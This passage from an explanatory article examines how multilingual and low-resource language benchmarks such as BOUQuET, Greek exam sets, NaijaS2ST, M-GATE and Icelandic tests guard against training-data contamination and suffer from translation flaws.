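2. The text had to cover a list of linguistic features, such as questions, negation, unusual word orders, different tenses, grammatical gender, slang and emojis.
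3. The linguists translated their own sentences into English and added notes on the context.
4. They then translated the other linguists' sentences from English into their own language, so that every sentence existed in every language.

The first version had 1,750 sentences in French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The team planned to keep 522 of them hidden at first. Another 250 in Egyptian Arabic later brought the total to 2,000. One Arabic paragraph is a recipe for a well-known Egyptian dish, and a Chinese one explains how to set up a phone's screen lock.

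This process keeps copied sentences out of the test set if the linguists follow the instructions, but the set may still contain semantic duplicates of existing text, since many people have written instructions for setting up a screen lock.

By March 2026, the test covered 275 languages, according to *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which presents Meta's translation system for 1,600 languages. *Omnilingual MT* places 101 of the 275 in the two lowest of its five resource levels.

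### What BOUQuET's hidden sentences protect

Andrews and colleagues note that BOUQuET was free of contamination when they created it. They add that any part they publish may leak into training data, so they keep one part hidden. The dataset's description page, Meta's *BOUQuET*, lists 504 public development sentences, 854 public test sentences and 632 hidden sentences.

Meta's *BOUQuET translation leaderboard* uses the public development sentences, so the hidden sentences do not protect its rankings. A developer who trained on the public sentences could rise in the rankings without translating any better. Meta could detect this by testing the model on the hidden sentences, but outsiders could not.

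Some of BOUQuET's hidden text may also be available elsewhere. In Mozilla Data Collective's *Sentence translation difficulty in English* (2026), speakers of six Indigenous languages of Pakistan, including Kalasha and Balti, rated how hard BOUQuET's English sentences were to translate. The file has 1,990 sentences, which matches the total for BOUQuET's three parts (504, 854 and 632), so it seems to include the English side of the hidden part. If so, a model could have seen the reference answers for translation into English, though not the Kalasha or Balti sentences that go with them.

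People who download BOUQuET must share their contact details and agree not to repost it where web crawlers could find it. They must also promise to keep it out of the training data of any model they use it to evaluate. Someone testing a commercial model can't guarantee this. The file also has a Creative Commons licence that generally allows copying and sharing, so it is unclear how far the extra terms bind anyone. The terms are meant to protect the test, and they give the six language communities no control over who uses their work.

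### Withholding exam questions in Greek

In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) built two tests from Greek exams and kept part of each private. One has 1,766 questions from entrance exams for selective schools, of which they withheld the 64 from 2019. The other has 1,540 questions from the national university entrance exams, of which they withheld the 222 from 2026.

The original exam papers were already online, so only the prepared versions, which match each question to its answer, are private. Kyriazi and colleagues think models are very unlikely to have memorised question-answer pairs from the messy original files, but they don't rule it out.

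The 2026 questions offer better protection against contamination than the 2019 ones. Llama 3.1, its Greek adaptation KriKri and Qwen3 came out in 2024 and 2025, so they can't have trained on exams from 2026. The 2019 exams had already been online for years when those models came out. This advantage will disappear as developers release newer models, even if the researchers never publish their private set.

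The four models ranked similarly on the private and public questions. This is mildly reassuring, but contamination could have raised every model's public score by a similar amount without changing the ranking.

### Adding fresh sentences to older ones

In *NaijaS2ST*, Maltais, Jeon and colleagues (2026) present a speech translation dataset that pairs English with Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They took 5,000 sentences from three existing datasets for training. To reduce contamination, they added 1,000 English sentences from the website of VOA, an American broadcaster, and reserved 1,000 sentences for evaluation.

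The added English sentences were already on the VOA website, where any crawler could have collected them. The recordings were new, and the versions in the Nigerian languages seem to have been new too. A model translating Yoruba speech into English might therefore have been trained on the English answer, but not together with the Yoruba recording.

NaijaS2ST could also contaminate an older test, because its training sentences include all 1,997 from NTREX, a news translation test in 128 languages. If a developer trains a model on NaijaS2ST, NTREX is no longer a fair test of that model in the languages NaijaS2ST covers. FLEURS creates the same problem for FLORES.

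Maltais and colleagues released the whole dataset, so other researchers can repeat their tests, but future models may train on it. Changing the names in FLORES, as Chen and colleagues did, is another way to refresh an old test, but future models may also train on the new sentences once they are public.

Even text that really is new protects against contamination only temporarily. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests how well models predict recently published text, warns that a model may have seen copies of the text and that recorded publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete. It recommends replacing the text regularly as new models appear. This is much easier in English than in a language with one newspaper, where evaluators may have to wait months for enough new text.

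### Deleting test sentences from the training data

Developers can avoid some contamination without writing new test material. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, Zolkepli (2026) tested speech recognisers on 25 recordings in each of 50 low-resource languages, then fine-tuned them on other recordings from the same large collection. The collection combines many datasets, several of which repeat the same Bible verses, so removing only the test recordings would not have been enough to prevent contamination.

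Zolkepli therefore removed every recording of a test sentence from all the datasets used for training. A script then checked that no test recording, test sentence or identical audio remained. The training data still had 129,236 recordings, totalling 279 hours.

This protects a test only from the training that the researcher controls. The 28 recognisers had already been trained on other data, and 151 of the 1,250 test recordings came from FLEURS. Of these, 18 were in the FLEURS training set, so a model trained on that set had already been trained on part of the test. On FLEURS recordings that were not in Zolkepli's collection, the median model kept 79% of its improvement from fine-tuning, which suggests that most of the gain did not depend on the particular test.

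Alastruey and colleagues similarly reserved the Gospel of John for testing, because the Gospels are available in more languages than any other books of the Bible and John differs most from the other three. Even so, about 30% of John's verses are close in meaning to verses elsewhere in the Bible. The researchers also expect that existing models have trained on the entire Bible.

The evaluation uses the Bible anyway because many languages have nothing else. Its three test sets (the Bible, FLORES+ and BOUQuET) cover 1,714 language varieties. FLORES+ covers 213 and BOUQuET 275, so the Bible is the only one of the three available for at least 1,226 varieties.

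### Can other researchers repeat the test?

A fully private test offers more protection, but outsiders have to trust its owner. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, including Dzongkha, Fijian and Kinyarwanda. RWS, the language services company that owns the test, has used it on more than 50 models. The company publishes the results and some sample items but keeps the actual test items private.

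Anyone can see a model's score, but only RWS can check it, test another model on the same items or investigate why a model did badly in Fijian. If the company stopped maintaining the test, researchers could no longer use it to compare new models with old ones.

Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, plans a 600-item test for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two written forms of Oshiwambo. About half of Namibian households speak an Oshiwambo dialect at home. Küpers plans to publish all the items but asks developers not to look at 180 of them while building their systems. Those 180 will determine the main score.

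This makes the results easy to reproduce. The 180 "blind" items will be unseen at launch because they have not been published before, but after that their protection will depend on developers choosing to follow the rule. A developer could also break it by accident, by using a web crawler that isn't set to skip the items. Küpers expects the references to end up in training data eventually and hopes the rule will slow this down.

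Publishing half of a test and keeping the other half private is a reasonable compromise. Other researchers can repeat the public half, while the owner watches for a growing gap between scores on the two halves. If the halves are equally difficult, such a gap suggests that the public scores are inflated. Equal difficulty is easier to achieve by dividing the items at random than by withholding one year's exams.

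### What happens when evaluators send items to commercial models?

Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Whether a private test stays protected after that depends on what the company does with the questions, which outsiders can't verify. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study that tested models on invented language rules, used new incognito sessions where possible and relied on the developers' documentation for the claim that responses were independent.

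Evaluators can reduce the risk by sending a company only the questions and keeping the reference answers on their own computers. In the controlled translation experiment, source sentences without their translations had little effect on scores.

Keeping a test set private becomes harder when researchers use another model to grade the answers, because the grader may need the reference answers. Kyriazi and colleagues ran their grading model on their own server. But they had Google's Gemini describe the exam diagrams and used an outside service, OpenRouter, to run two of the tested models, so some private questions may have reached other companies.

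M-GATE's translation task reveals more of the test to the company whose model is being tested than the grammar task does. The model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three models from different companies compare the result with the original. The original sentence also serves as the reference answer, so the company receives the question and the answer together. In the grammar task, the model receives a sentence without being told whether it is correct.

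Running a model on one's own computer avoids the problem, but this is possible only for models that developers let people download. Even Hao and colleagues, whose Frisian sentences were unpublished, sent OpenAI imperfect transcripts of them when testing GPT-5.1.

### How many items can a small community supply?

Recording sentences can be cheap once someone has written them. Maltais and colleagues recruited 72 speakers for each of three languages, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and paid them $15 for every 250 recordings. At that rate, 18,000 recordings in each language cost $1,080, or 6 cents per recording. This doesn't include the cost of writing, translating, coordinating the work or replacing poor recordings.

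Finding translators can be harder. Volunteers completed only 18 of BOUQuET's 275 languages, 16 of them through Mozilla Common Voice, and Meta paid companies to translate the rest. Küpers has two translators, and about 40 volunteers to review the translations and judge model output. Both translators will also independently translate the same 30 items to show how much two good translations can differ.

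A small test gives imprecise scores. If items are independent and each answer is either right or wrong, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the share of all such items that the model would get right, and *n* is the number of items in the test. The next table applies this to a model that gets 70% right. Translation scores work differently, so the figures for BOUQuET and the Oshiwambo test are only a guide.

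| Set of items | Number of items | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One linguistic feature in the Oshiwambo blind set | About 9 | ±30 points |
| Private Greek school exam questions | 64 | ±11 points |
| Whole Oshiwambo blind set | 180 | ±7 points |
| Private Greek university exam questions | 222 | ±6 points |
| Hidden BOUQuET sentences | 632 | ±4 points |

Küpers calls nine items a working minimum for comparing systems on a feature such as negation, but the margin of error is then so wide that only very large differences would be informative. Measuring a 70% score to within 3 percentage points takes about 900 items.

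Small private sets are also poor at detecting contamination. On the Greek university exams, a model's scores on the 1,318 public and 222 private questions would have to differ by more than about 6.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. Even then, the cause could be a difference in difficulty, because some years' exams are harder than others.

Holding items back makes the shortage worse. If a community can supply 600 items and keeps 180 private, developers have only 420 to find and fix mistakes with. For a language with no other test, it may be more useful to publish everything and write a small new set later.

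### Writing in the language or translating into it

Linguists wrote BOUQuET's sentences in eight major languages, and the English and 266 other versions are translations. A leak in any of the major languages could therefore cause inherited contamination in all the others. Starting from eight languages makes the test less centred on English but doesn't remove this risk.

Providing the source text in languages other than English helps with translation quality. A Guarani translator, for example, is more likely to know Spanish than English and can work from the Spanish version. Alastruey and colleagues found that having French, Indonesian, Swahili and Spanish versions made it easier to find translators. Companies that worked only from English delivered poorer translations, drove up costs and failed to complete much of the work.

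Translation can also remove the features that the writers were asked to include. English has only one common word for "you", so a Hindi sentence can lose its level of politeness when translated through English. The linguists' notes on context are meant to prevent this. For MeDLEy, a training dataset built in a similar way, Alastruey and colleagues found that most grammatical features survived translation more than half the time, so many could still be lost.

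M-GATE avoids contamination in its grammar task by having linguists write sentences in each language, including Fijian and Dzongkha. The linguists target features that English lacks, check one another's work and select the hardest items. Hao and colleagues took a simpler approach and had a native speaker write 100 Frisian sentences.

When test items are written natively in each language, the languages no longer share the same sentences, so a lower score in Fijian than in Finnish may mean that the Fijian items are harder. M-GATE also requires an accepted written standard, so Burkert and colleagues excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts. Many small languages would have the same difficulty.

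### Unseen items can still be bad items

A newly translated question may be useless even if it appears in no training corpus. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined 12 Icelandic tests. Three of the researchers, all with backgrounds in Icelandic linguistics, independently rated random samples of up to 250 items as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

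| Test | How its creators made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag-IS | Machine translation | No valid items |
| MMLU-IS | Machine translation | Fewer than 10% valid |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | Machine translation | 20% valid |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | Machine translation with some local names | 55% valid |
| MultiWikiQA-IS | A language model wrote questions from Wikipedia | Fewer than half valid |
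| WinoGrande-IS | Human translation and adaptation | No severely flawed items |

One ARC item consisted only of the Icelandic word for "gases", repeated 399 times. In another, the software replaced Louis Pasteur's surname with an Icelandic one, so the question was about the inventor "Louis Guðmundsson". Such errors can lower the score of a model that knows Icelandic well. They could also hide contamination by cancelling out points that a model gained from having seen the English original.

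Paying for human translation does not always prevent this. Bandarkar and colleagues said human experts created Belebele without machine translation, yet the answer marked correct for one Icelandic question is the word for the bird "turkey" instead of the country. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect the translators used machine translation for at least some of the work.

The ratings are imprecise. The MMLU sample had only 28 items, the raters sometimes knew which tests were machine-translated, and they often disagreed about how serious an error was. But none of the three raters considered any of the 250 HellaSwag items valid, so the poor result for that test does not depend on how strictly they judged errors.

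Text that Icelanders wrote can also make a bad test. EuroEval's grammar test, ScaLA, takes sentences from transcripts of parliamentary speeches and treats them as correct, but some contain notes such as "Speaker rings" that interrupt the grammar. The software also deletes words to create errors, but some sentences were still correct after the deletion. A native speaker would probably have noticed both problems quickly.

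Tests built from native text can also be contaminated. All three question-answering tests in the audit draw on Wikipedia, so their passages may well be in models' training data. Ingimundarson and colleagues recommend having native speakers write new tests and auditing those tests for contamination.

The researchers could find these errors because the tests were public. If the Fijian part of a private test had similar mistakes, outsiders would see only low scores and might conclude that the models were bad at Fijian. To catch them, the owner would have to let independent speakers inspect the items, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, and a small community may have few people available.
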